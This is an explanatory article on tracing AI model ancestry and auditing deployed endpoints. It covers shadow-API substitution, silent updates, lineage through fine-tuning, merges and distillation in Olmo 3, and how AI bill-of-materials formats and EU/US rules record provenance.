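When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can only compare one endpoint with another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in regions where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.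 On six test endpoints whose contents they knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, but that rate is estimated from only six endpoints. The sample also covers only three popular resellers, so the failure rate doesn't apply to official services.

Endpoints that matched the right model did not always behave the same way. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, so an auditor who checked only the model's identity would have approved them. But they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

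### Silent updates

A correct identification can go out of date, because providers change the models, software and hardware behind an endpoint, often without telling users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over time. In experiments on models the researchers ran themselves, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

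At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the equality test. The rate of detected changes on the commercial endpoints was about 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only text. It looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. To find them, it sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different answers. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, which shows up in later answers to the same prompts. Tests on 131 endpoints found suitable prompts for most of them.

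A hash of the weights can't detect changes to other parts of a deployed system. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. They also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Suppose a hospital tests an endpoint on March 1 and records which model it matched. In June, it investigates a harmful answer from April 10. An explosion of the March record returns the ancestors of the March model, but a different model may have produced the answer. Regular monitoring could narrow down when a change occurred, but it compares the endpoint only with its own past. The hospital would still need the March test to identify the original model and a new test after each change to identify the current one.

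CISA asks for a new SBOM with every software version, but acknowledges that cloud services change so often that exchanging SBOMs could overwhelm both the producer and the operator. It mentions the option of providing them through an API that captures snapshots. The hospital could then look up the provider's SBOM for April 10, but would still have to trust that the provider had described that day's model correctly.

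## Inclusion and derivation in an AI model's history

Suppose the hospital knows which weights produced the harmful answer on April 10, and the provider's SBOM links them to a base model. The link could mean that the deployed model contains the base weights, as a car contains a bolt. More often it means only that training started from the base weights, and every weight may have changed since. Explosion and implosion follow both kinds of link in the same way, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind a link is can misread a correct answer.

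In practice, an edge is an inclusion edge if an auditor can find the earlier artifact inside the later one and match its hash, or the hashes of its parts. Otherwise it is a derivation edge.

| Operation | Edge from the ancestor | Can an auditor get the ancestor back? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter kept separate | Inclusion | Yes, exactly |
| Adapter folded in | Derivation | Only with a copy of the adapter, and apart from rounding |
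| Full fine-tuning | Derivation | No |
| Quantization | Derivation | Approximately |
| Merge | Derivation, one edge per ancestor | Only with the other ancestors and the proportions |
| Distillation | Derivation, by way of a dataset | No |
| Synthetic data generation | Derivation, from model to dataset | No |
| Copying one dataset into another | Inclusion | Yes, while the data exist |

### What each operation leaves behind

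A model that uses an adapter can have either an inclusion edge or a derivation edge to its base. For a layer with base weights W, an adapter D and an input x, the model computes Wx + Dx. If the base and adapter are stored as separate files, the model includes the base, and anyone can check the base file's hash against that of the published file. Developers can also merge the adapter into the base by storing only the sum W′ = W + D. The merged model gives the same answers, apart from rounding, but it is derived from the base because its file no longer contains W. An auditor who has D can subtract it from W′ to recover W, apart from rounding, but W′ alone isn't enough, because a merged weight of 0.25 could be 0.20 + 0.05 or 0.24 + 0.01.

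Full fine-tuning also ends with W + D, but D is the sum of many small changes to potentially every weight and isn't stored as a separate file. Running the training backwards isn't practical because each step overwrites the weights it started from. An auditor who suspects a particular base can still compare it with the fine-tuned model, though this is a statistical test rather than a direct inspection.

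Quantization rounds each weight. With a step of 0.1, both 0.237 and 0.243 become 0.2, so the auditor can't recover the original digits but knows each weight to within 0.05. A declared ancestor is easier to check after quantization than after training. If the record gives the method and settings, and the method always produces the same output, the auditor can quantize the ancestor again and compare hashes.

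A merged model's weights alone don't identify the models that were merged. A weight of 0.4 could be the average of 0.2 and 0.6, or of 0.1 and 0.7. An auditor who has all the candidate models can often estimate the proportions of each.

In distillation, the only link between the two models is a dataset of the first model's outputs. The record therefore needs two derivation edges with the dataset between them, and the first edge is synthetic data generation. Some of the first model's traits can pass to the second through the text, but its name usually doesn't. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, they removed examples that mentioned other model developers. Before training the larger model, they also removed answers written under another model's identity. This filtering is sensible because Olmo might otherwise give the wrong name, but it also removes the most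 direct evidence of which model wrote the data.

Edge labels don't always make the operation clear. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) extracted declared links from the metadata of 2.56 million models on Hugging Face. They counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. They define a merge in the usual way, but one of their examples is Nvidia's Eagle 2.5, which has merge links to a Qwen language model with 7 billion weights and to SigLIP 2, a Google image model with about 400 million. These two models can't be averaged weight by weight. Nvidia presumably connected them as parts of a larger model, which is closer to inclusion than to derivation.

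### Exploding Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think is a good candidate for a full explosion because its developers published so much about it. The table covers the version with 32 billion weights. Its last column lists models used to prepare the data and may be incomplete.

| Stage | Dataset | Amount | Models behind the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.5 trillion tokens | Gemma 3 screened documents for personal information; Llama, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labelled examples for a topic classifier |
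| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini, QwQ and several Qwen models wrote or rewrote text |
| Long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B wrote exercises |
| Fine-tuning | Dolci Think SFT | 2.25 million examples | QwQ and DeepSeek R1 wrote answers; GPT-4.1 wrote tests for code |
| Preference training | Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers | Qwen 3 32B wrote the better answers and Qwen 3 0.6B the worse ones |
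| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL | About 105,000 prompts | Qwen 3 32B scored answers; GPT-4.1 rewrote prompts; Olmo 3 7B helped to filter out easy problems |

The amounts matter even at the first stage. Dolma 3 Mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped the larger model's run at 5.5 trillion. An edge that gives only the dataset's name therefore includes about 430 billion tokens the run never used. An implosion from a document found only in those tokens would wrongly return the model.

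The factory's arithmetic for the lamp's screws also works well between datasets, because the web pages in a dataset can still be counted after it is mixed into another. About 66% of the long-document mix is a sample of the midtraining mix, and 22.5% of the midtraining mix is high-quality web pages. If the sample kept those proportions, about 15 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the long-document stage came from these pages (0.66 × 0.225 × 100 billion). The calculation can't be extended to the weights, because there is no count of how much of a finished model is web pages.

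Some ancestor models affect a dataset without adding anything to it that can be counted. Dolma 3 Mix's developers used Gemma 3's classifications to drop 4.9% of the academic PDFs they had at that point, but the dataset contains no text written by Gemma 3.

One level below the datasets, the explosion reaches models whose own training data is unpublished. If we add up the midtraining sources that Ettinger and colleagues attribute to particular models, OpenAI's models wrote or rewrote about 7.7 billion tokens, mostly multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit posts. Alibaba's Qwen and QwQ models account for another 22 billion, and Google's Gemini for about 0.2 billion. Together, these make up at least 30% of the midtraining mix. This gap in the record exists even though the developers of the midtrained model released all their data.

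An auditor can learn more at some of these dead ends than at others. Anyone can download Qwen 3 32B and hash its weights, so the hash identifies that node even though nothing below it is public. GPT-4.1's weights are not public, so an auditor can identify it only by its name and API endpoint.

The branch through OLMo 2 can be traced further down. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on that earlier family, says its developers released the weights, the full training data, the code and thousands of checkpoints. But this branch soon leads back to OpenAI, because the developers used GPT-4o to judge answers for OLMo 2's preference data.

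Such derivation edges already have legal consequences. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use two datasets, SwallowMath and SwallowCode, whose creators had used Meta's Llama models to rewrite existing text and code. As they read the Llama licence, any model trained on this material would need "Llama" in its name, so they made their own versions with Qwen models instead. Even if trained on the original datasets, Olmo 3 would not have contained any of Llama's weights, so a record limited to inclusion edges would not have shown the naming requirement.

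### Counting routes

Most derivation edges have no natural quantity, so the simplest replacement for the quantity matrix Q is a matrix A whose entries are 1 if developers used the row's artifact directly to make the column's artifact, and 0 otherwise. The total requirements formula still works, but each entry of (I − A)⁻¹ is now the number of routes from an ancestor to a descendant.

Olmo 3 Think has several routes because its developers merged weights three times. They averaged two midtraining runs, averaged the last three checkpoints from the long-document stage, and then combined two fine-tuning runs that used different learning rates (the size of each training step).

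| Artifact | Made directly from | Routes from the pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining run 1 | Pre-trained weights | 1 |
| Midtraining run 2 | Pre-trained weights | 1 |
| Midtrained model | Both runs | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Long-document checkpoint, step 10,000 | Midtrained model | 2 |
| Long-document checkpoint, step 11,000 | Step 10,000 | 2 |
| Long-document checkpoint, step 11,921 | Step 11,000 | 2 |
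| Olmo 3 Base | All three checkpoints | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Fine-tuning run 1 | Olmo 3 Base | 6 |
| Fine-tuning run 2 | Olmo 3 Base | 6 |
| Fine-tuned model | Both runs | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Preference-trained model | Fine-tuned model | 12 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Preference-trained model | 12 |

In the factory example, a total of 13 meant that a buyer should order 13 units of C. Here, the 12 counts routes between Olmo 3 Think and its pre-trained weights. If someone recorded each stage as a single node, the count would drop to 1 without any change to the model. So the 12 doesn't mean that the model contains those weights twelve times, or that they matter twelve times as much as the reinforcement learning data, which has one route.

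The count also does not reflect large differences in the amount of training. To make Olmo 3.1 Think, the developers continued the reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same dataset. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The two versions have the same ancestors, and each has 12 routes from the pre-trained weights.

Another problem is that an extra route can only increase the count, whereas an ancestor's influence can be negative. In preference training, the developers used answers from Qwen 3 0.6B as examples of what to avoid. When they tested this method on a development version of the 7-billion-weight model, further fine-tuning on the better answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference training on both sets raised it to 72.9. An explosion that lists the two Qwen models without their roles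 would not show that training pushed Olmo towards one and away from the other.

Merges are the only operation here with natural fractions. We could enter each midtraining run as 1/2, each long-document checkpoint as 1/3, and the two fine-tuning runs as whatever shares the developers gave them. If every training edge stays at 1, the routes from the pre-trained weights then add up to 1 instead of 12. But that total would be 1 however long the later training lasted, because there is no agreed way to divide a trained model into shares such as 80% starting weights and 20% new data. For most audits, it is most useful to check whether an entry is zero, which shows whether the record contains any route.

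### Why order matters

A BOM doesn't list the order of assembly, and for many products the order doesn't affect what the finished product contains. Order matters in training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Training on the same documents in a different order can produce a different model. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Document X pulls the weight halfway towards 4, and document Y pulls it halfway towards 8. If the model trains on X first, the weight goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5. If it trains on Y first, the weight goes from 0 to 4, and X then leaves it at 4.

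The two midtraining runs for Olmo 3 show the same effect at full size. Both started from the same weights and used the same data mix, shuffled differently. One scored 66.8 on a set of mathematics tests and 38.4 on code, while the other scored 65.4 and 39.3. These differences are small, but the resulting weights differ and so have different hashes, even though an explosion would return the same list for both.

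The order of whole stages can matter more. Ettinger and colleagues focused on removing test questions from the midtraining and long-document data, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Companies also order the stages differently. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on long documents before midtraining, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on them afterwards. An auditor investigating a contaminated dataset would want to know when the model was trained on it, so each edge needs a stage and a position, as in a factory's routing. To repeat the run, the auditor would also need the random seed that set the order of the data.

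### How loops open up

Models now write so much training data that a careless record soon contains loops. For example, OLMo 2 Instruct wrote exercises that the developers inserted into long documents, and these documents make up 16% of Olmo 3's long-document mix. A graph that uses a single "Olmo" node for both versions would show the model as its own ancestor.

A single "Olmo 3" node would still have a loop, even if OLMo 2 has its own node. To filter the reinforcement learning problems for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, the developers had its preference-trained checkpoint attempt each one, and dropped those it solved too easily. They then used the filtered set as the starting point for the larger model's problems. Giving the two sizes and their checkpoints separate nodes removes the loop. The smaller model then becomes an ancestor of the larger one, although none of its weights went into the larger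 model.

Separate nodes turn the loop into a chain of alternating models (M) and datasets (D), such as M₀ → D₁ → M₁ → D₂ → M₂, so the number of routes is finite again.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored answers at every step. To save time, the Olmo developers load new weights into the copies that generate answers without waiting for answers in progress to finish, so one answer can begin with one version of the weights and end with another. The history has no loop, because every token came from weights that already existed, but recording it exactly would mean listing thousands of versions and noting where each answer switched between them. It is more practical to treat the whole run as one node and record the starting checkpoint, the prompts, whatever scored the answers, and the fact that the model generated them itself.

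### Family trees on Hugging Face

Few models have a history as well documented as Olmo 3's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies the links that uploaders declared among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. These links connect fine-tuned models, adapters, quantized copies and merges to the models they came from.

Without merges, each family forms a tree. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, has 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization, and only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep. A tree has one route from the base to any descendant, so the explosion of a model is a single chain. A merge has several parents, so it can create several routes and join families that were separate.

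Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than the other operations, but suggested that merges could eventually connect nearly all the models on the site. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, the largest connected group contained 299,490 of the 685,139 models, or 44%, by February 2026. The grouping ignores the direction of the arrows, so two models with no common base can be in the same group just because someone merged their descendants.

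Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely related models resemble each other by comparing the words in their metadata, such as the licence, language and task, and giving more weight to rare terms. This part of the study covered only fine-tuned models. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, were on average more similar to each other than to that ancestor. The general pattern held with other measures and when the researchers compared the models' documentation pages instead.

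Random changes would produce the opposite result. If every descendant changed 10% of its traits at random, it would differ from its ancestor in 10% of them, but from a sibling in up to about 19%. Siblings must therefore tend to change in the same direction. The researchers found several such trends, including shorter lists of supported languages and a shift towards English. Descendants' documentation pages were about half as long as the ancestor's, and about 30% contained a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some of the resemblance between siblings may come from the software that people use to fine-tune and upload models.

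None of these comparisons involved the weights. Two siblings can have almost identical descriptions after training on very different data. An auditor who filled in a missing edge by picking the model with the most similar description would often pick a sibling instead of the ancestor, and the similarity wouldn't show which model came first.

Licences also changed in about 15% of the links, usually towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Yet when descendants of Gemma models list a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma agreement. A company that read only the descendant's page could miss the obligation. Explosion would help here even though the link is a derivation, because the auditor only needs to know that the model came from Gemma, not whether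 any of the original weights remain.

However, the graphs in both Hugging Face studies link models only to other models. They could show that Olmo 3 Think descends from Olmo 3 Base, but not that models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek generated some of the data for the stages after pre-training.

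## What AI bill-of-materials formats and rules ask for

An AI BOM can record the links that Hugging Face's metadata leaves out, from a model to its datasets and from a dataset to the models that generated it. Whether it records them depends on which fields its format has and whether anyone requires the author to fill them in.

### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements for an AI BOM in May 2026. It divides the 50 elements into seven clusters.

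| Cluster | Elements | Where ancestry can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Dependency relationship |
| System-level properties | 9 | List of system components |
| Models | 13 | Model description, model producer, training properties |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Dataset provenance, dataset dependency relationship |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Nowhere |
| Security properties | 4 | Nowhere |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Nowhere |

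The minimum elements are voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with parallel duties in the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

Suppose a supplier makes a model called Clinic 7B by fine-tuning all the weights of Base 7B on clinic letters. The G7 guidance gives the supplier two places to record Base 7B as the ancestor. One is the dependency relationship, which can state that one component "includes" another or is "largely derived from" it. The other is the model description, which also covers the model's capabilities and limitations and is the only place where the guidance mentions a model's predecessor. The supplier could therefore write "fine-tuned from Base 7B" in the description and use the dependency relationship only for software libraries.

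A program can follow the first kind of entry if it contains identifiers for both models. The second is a sentence, so a person or a language model has to interpret it before anyone can add an edge to the graph. The G7 agencies leave implementation details out of scope and don't say which kind of entry to use. An explosion that reads only the dependency field could therefore return no ancestors for Clinic 7B, even though the supplier has named its base model and followed the guidance.

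Readers could also disagree about which ancestors the wording covers. Clinic 7B is clearly "largely derived" from Base 7B. It is less clear whether Olmo 3 is largely derived from Qwen 3 0.6B, whose answers Olmo 3's developers used as examples of what to avoid. The model description groups together models used for "distillation or finetuning", so a reader may not be able to tell whether an ancestor supplied weights or text.

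Datasets have their own dependency field, which mixes the software used to prepare a dataset with the earlier datasets it came from. For synthetic data, the provenance field covers the methods used to create it, but the guidance doesn't specifically list the name of the model that generated it. None of the 50 elements links a dataset to the model trained on it. A record for a system with two models could therefore list both models and all their datasets without showing which model was trained on which data.

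Implosion is less well supported than explosion. The model description can include "known derivative models", but the developer of a popular base model will know about only some of them.

### One fine-tuned model in two formats

The G7 elements describe what to record, and a file format determines how to record it. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used formats. Both can represent Clinic 7B in a form that a program can traverse.

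The current version of CycloneDX is 1.7, and CycloneDX expects the standards body Ecma International to approve version 2.0 in December 2026. The format treats a model as a component of the type "machine-learning-model" and lists the models it came from under "pedigree". This is a shortened record for Clinic 7B:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
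      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "clinic-7b",
      "name": "Clinic 7B",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "bom-ref": "base-7b",
          "name": "Base 7B",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/examplelab/base-7b@4f1c9a2"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "letters" }]
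        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "letters",
    "name": "Clinic letters, March 2026 snapshot"
  }],
  "formulation": [{
    "workflows": [{
      "bom-ref": "run-1",
      "uid": "run-1",
      "name": "Fine-tuning",
      "taskTypes": ["build"],
      "inputs": [
        { "resource": { "ref": "base-7b" } },
        { "resource": { "ref": "letters" } }
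      ],
      "outputs": [{ "type": "artifact", "resource": { "ref": "clinic-7b" } }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The "purl", or package URL, identifies the base model by its host, publisher, name and revision. The "formulation" part describes the fine-tuning run as a step with inputs and outputs, much like a factory's routing.

SPDX 3 keeps the artifacts and the links between them separate. The current specification, SPDX (2024), is version 3.0.1. It has optional sets of fields, called profiles, for AI models and for datasets. A shortened record of the same model, without the document's header and other required details, looks like this:

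```json
{
  "@graph": [
    { "type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "ex:clinic-7b",
      "name": "Clinic 7B" },
    { "type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "ex:base-7b",
      "name": "Base 7B", "software_packageVersion": "4f1c9a2" },
    { "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage", "spdxId": "ex:letters",
      "name": "Clinic letters, March 2026 snapshot" },
    { "type": "build_Build", "spdxId": "ex:run-1",
      "name": "Fine-tuning" },

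    { "type": "Relationship", "from": "ex:clinic-7b",
      "relationshipType": "descendantOf", "to": ["ex:base-7b"] },
    { "type": "Relationship", "from": "ex:clinic-7b",
      "relationshipType": "trainedOn", "to": ["ex:letters"] },
    { "type": "LifecycleScopedRelationship", "scope": "build",
      "from": "ex:run-1", "relationshipType": "hasInput",
      "to": ["ex:base-7b", "ex:letters"] },
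    { "type": "LifecycleScopedRelationship", "scope": "build",
      "from": "ex:run-1", "relationshipType": "hasOutput",
      "to": ["ex:clinic-7b"] }
  ]
}
```

SPDX names each relationship so that it completes a sentence, such as "Clinic 7B is a descendant of Base 7B". This relationship points from the descendant to the ancestor, so a program has to reverse it to build a parts graph. The program also has to treat "Base 7B is an ancestor of Clinic 7B" as the same link.

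An explosion works on either record. It returns Base 7B and the clinic letters, then uses the base's identifier to look for a record of Base 7B and repeats the search. This requires a precise identifier. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* includes an example whose ancestor is a Llama model from Meta, but the ancestor's package URL gives a name and no revision.

An auditor can't carry out an implosion from Base 7B's record alone. Both formats let a publisher list a model's descendants, but a record written before Clinic 7B existed can't list it. The auditor has to follow ancestor links in reverse through other suppliers' records, and collecting those records is outside the scope of both formats.

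### What the formats can't distinguish

Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX has a separate link type for each way of making one model from another. In SPDX, a fine-tuned model, a quantized copy and a merge would all be descendants of the original. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, says the first release candidate of the next version has 76 relationship types, up from 59. CycloneDX's list of AI properties includes labels for tuning methods such as supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. However, the property is "tuning_method" in the list and "tune_method" in the guide, so a program that searches for one spelling would miss the other.

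CycloneDX's guide also recommends recording adapters in the pedigree, along with fine-tuning and quantization. When an adapter ships separately from its base, the pedigree doesn't show whether the product contains the base or was only derived from it. Whoever writes the bill of materials would need to add the base as an ordinary component to show that the product still contains it.

Distillation is easier to represent, at least in SPDX. Three links describe DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model: R1 "generates" a dataset, the distilled model is "trainedOn" that dataset, and the distilled model is a "descendantOf" the original Qwen. An auditor can then tell which ancestor the weights came from and which one generated the training text.

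A file can leave out a model's ancestry entirely and still pass a validity check. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only two top-level fields, the name of the format and its version. SPDX makes only its core profile mandatory, so the AI and dataset profiles are optional.

### Marking unknown and withheld information

If Clinic 7B's record lists no ancestors beyond Base 7B, an auditor needs to know whether there are none, the supplier doesn't know, or the supplier won't say. The formats only partly distinguish these cases.

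| Situation | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | Composition marked "complete" | Relationship marked "complete" |
| Something is missing | Composition marked "incomplete" | Relationship marked "incomplete" |
| The author can't say | Composition marked "unknown" | "noAssertion" |
| The author is withholding it | Dataset marked "private", or a written note | No separate value |

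In CycloneDX, a mark of completeness applies to a stated part of the record, such as a component's parts or its dependencies. The guide marks its record for Alibaba's Qwen-7B as "complete" because it lists every file in the model's repository. The training data isn't in the repository, so a record can be marked complete while most of the model's ancestry is missing.

CycloneDX also has a looser category, "variants", for components whose exact relation may not be known. This would suit a model so similar to another that an auditor suspects a common ancestor but can't tell which model came first.

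In its general SBOM elements of July 2026, CISA says an author who omits a required value should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Customers may treat a record as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The 2021 elements had only one category, "known unknowns". The new distinction helps auditors decide whether to press the supplier for a missing value or look for it elsewhere.

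CISA's definition of a dependency is less helpful for AI. It covers a component that another needs to operate, and the optional derivation link from 2021 is absent. Clinic 7B runs without a copy of Base 7B, so its supplier could leave Base 7B out of the record. If the supplier had made an adapter instead, the product would need Base 7B to run, and the record would have to list it. The two products could behave almost identically and inherit the same flaw from Base 7B.

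This undermines one of the main uses CISA gives for a full list of components. If a record doesn't list the component with a newly reported vulnerability, the customer should be able to conclude that the product isn't affected. That conclusion could be wrong for a fully fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning may leave a flaw from the base model intact. CISA already lets a record's author list code copied from another project as though it were an included component. The same convention would work for base models if suppliers agreed to use it.

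### Creating supply and demand for AI BOMs

*Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that existing guidance is still too loose for contracts (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). Friedman, who previously led the US government's work on SBOMs, and Leiserson argue that the G7's list can't serve as a minimum standard if it isn't mandatory, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently.

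One supply-side proposal starts with a shorter set of fields. The basic fields for a model include its identifiers, a hash or equivalent, the organisations that supplied and created it, and the model or models it was derived from. Base models would therefore have their own field instead of being mentioned in a general description. For datasets, the proposal puts original sources, earlier datasets, country of origin and processing history in a second group because these are harder to record consistently.

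They acknowledge that suppliers of the most widely used commercial models often treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, but they keep the fields and make bill-of-materials authors mark the gaps, hoping that customers will press for more information. An explosion still couldn't reach the missing ancestors, but the auditor would know where it had stopped.

Customers and regulators could require suppliers to keep an internal inventory that they don't have to share. Suppliers would then have to respond to new information about risks and answer questions about particular components. Friedman and Leiserson point to a US law that requires government contractors to certify that they don't use certain hardware from three Chinese companies. A similar rule for AI might require suppliers to certify that none of their models is derived from a named base model.

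That approach could start sooner because suppliers wouldn't need a common format. But the customer would get an answer without the graph behind it, and a supplier can't honestly rule out an ancestor if its own base model has an undisclosed history. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that relying on suppliers' attestations is a risk, and suggest reducing it through contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification.

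They recommend pursuing both sides together, ending with a shared AI BOM requirement. Their sample legislation gives an official 540 days to finalise the minimum elements after considering 21 suggested fields. Agencies would then have 180 days to update their rules to require an AI BOM in contracts for AI systems. Even if lawmakers adopted this timetable unchanged, new contracts might not include one for about two years.

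### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires several documents that contain parts of an AI BOM, though Friedman and Leiserson note that it does not specifically require an AI BOM itself. Its most detailed rules on ancestry apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers whose models were already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

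| Document | Who can read it | Ancestry it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training process; type and provenance of data |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Type and provenance of data |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Base models, main data sources and some models that wrote synthetic data |
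| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | Authorities | Pre-trained models from other companies; provenance of datasets |

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the first two documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary of training content.

The European Commission issued a template for that summary in July 2025. The template is the closest thing in current law to a public list of derivation edges. If a model is a modified version of another general-purpose model, the developer has to name the earlier model and link to its summary. The developer also has to name large public datasets, list the domains that supplied the most scraped content, and identify general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic training data. Under the last requirement, the developer of Olmo 3 would have to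 name models from OpenAI and Alibaba, even though none of them contributed weights.

The summary is less useful for an implosion because developers generally list only the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. If an attacker planted material on a small website, a search of every published summary could miss most of the models trained on it.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

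Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model, and takes on these duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

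Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore took about

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of the original training compute is about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02% of the original compute. A company would have to fine-tune it on about 1.8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

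A company above the threshold has to document its modification, including any new training data, but doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's records. An explosion therefore has to combine the company's documents with the original developer's. Below the threshold, the company has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, however much its fine-tuning changes the model's behavior. A model could pass through several companies this way, each adding training data without having to summarize it.

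The rules for high-risk systems partly fill this gap, because they depend on how a system is used instead of how much computing power went into it. If Clinic 7B were part of a high-risk medical product, the product's technical documentation would have to describe the training data and its provenance, and explain which third-party pre-trained models the supplier had used or modified, and how. But customers have no general right to see this documentation, and the duties start later than those for general-purpose models.

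A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The law's main duties apply from December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a one-level list is enough, and manufacturers don't have to make it public.

### US procurement and state rules

US rules require less information about a model's ancestry. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain documentation such as a model card, system card or data card. A model card may name the base model, but the rules don't require a traceable link to it.

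California's AB 2013 is the broader disclosure rule for training data. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to generative AI systems that developers make available to the public in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including the sources or owners, whether the data contain personal information, and whether the developers used synthetic data. The law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes a system's function or performance, however little computing power it uses.

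If the supplier of Clinic 7B offered the model to the public in California, the supplier would therefore have to describe the clinic letters, even though the fine-tuning is far below the EU threshold. But the law covers the data the developer itself used, and doesn't require the developer to name the base model or the models that wrote any synthetic data. So an auditor could learn about the last stage of training and still have no link to the earlier ones.

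## How much ancestry publishers declare

Few of these rules require a traceable link from a model to its ancestors, so the public record consists mostly of what publishers choose to declare. Hugging Face is a good place to measure how much they declare, because its metadata has standard fields for a model's base and its training datasets.

### The record on Hugging Face

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of the 1,922,385 models on the site on August 8, 2025. Publishers had named a base model for only 29.6% of them and a training dataset for 7.1% (136,890).

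Software developers have a stronger reason to list components than model publishers do. Installation tools use a file that lists the libraries a program needs, so a missing entry often stops the program from running. A fine-tuned model runs equally well whether or not its page mentions the base model.

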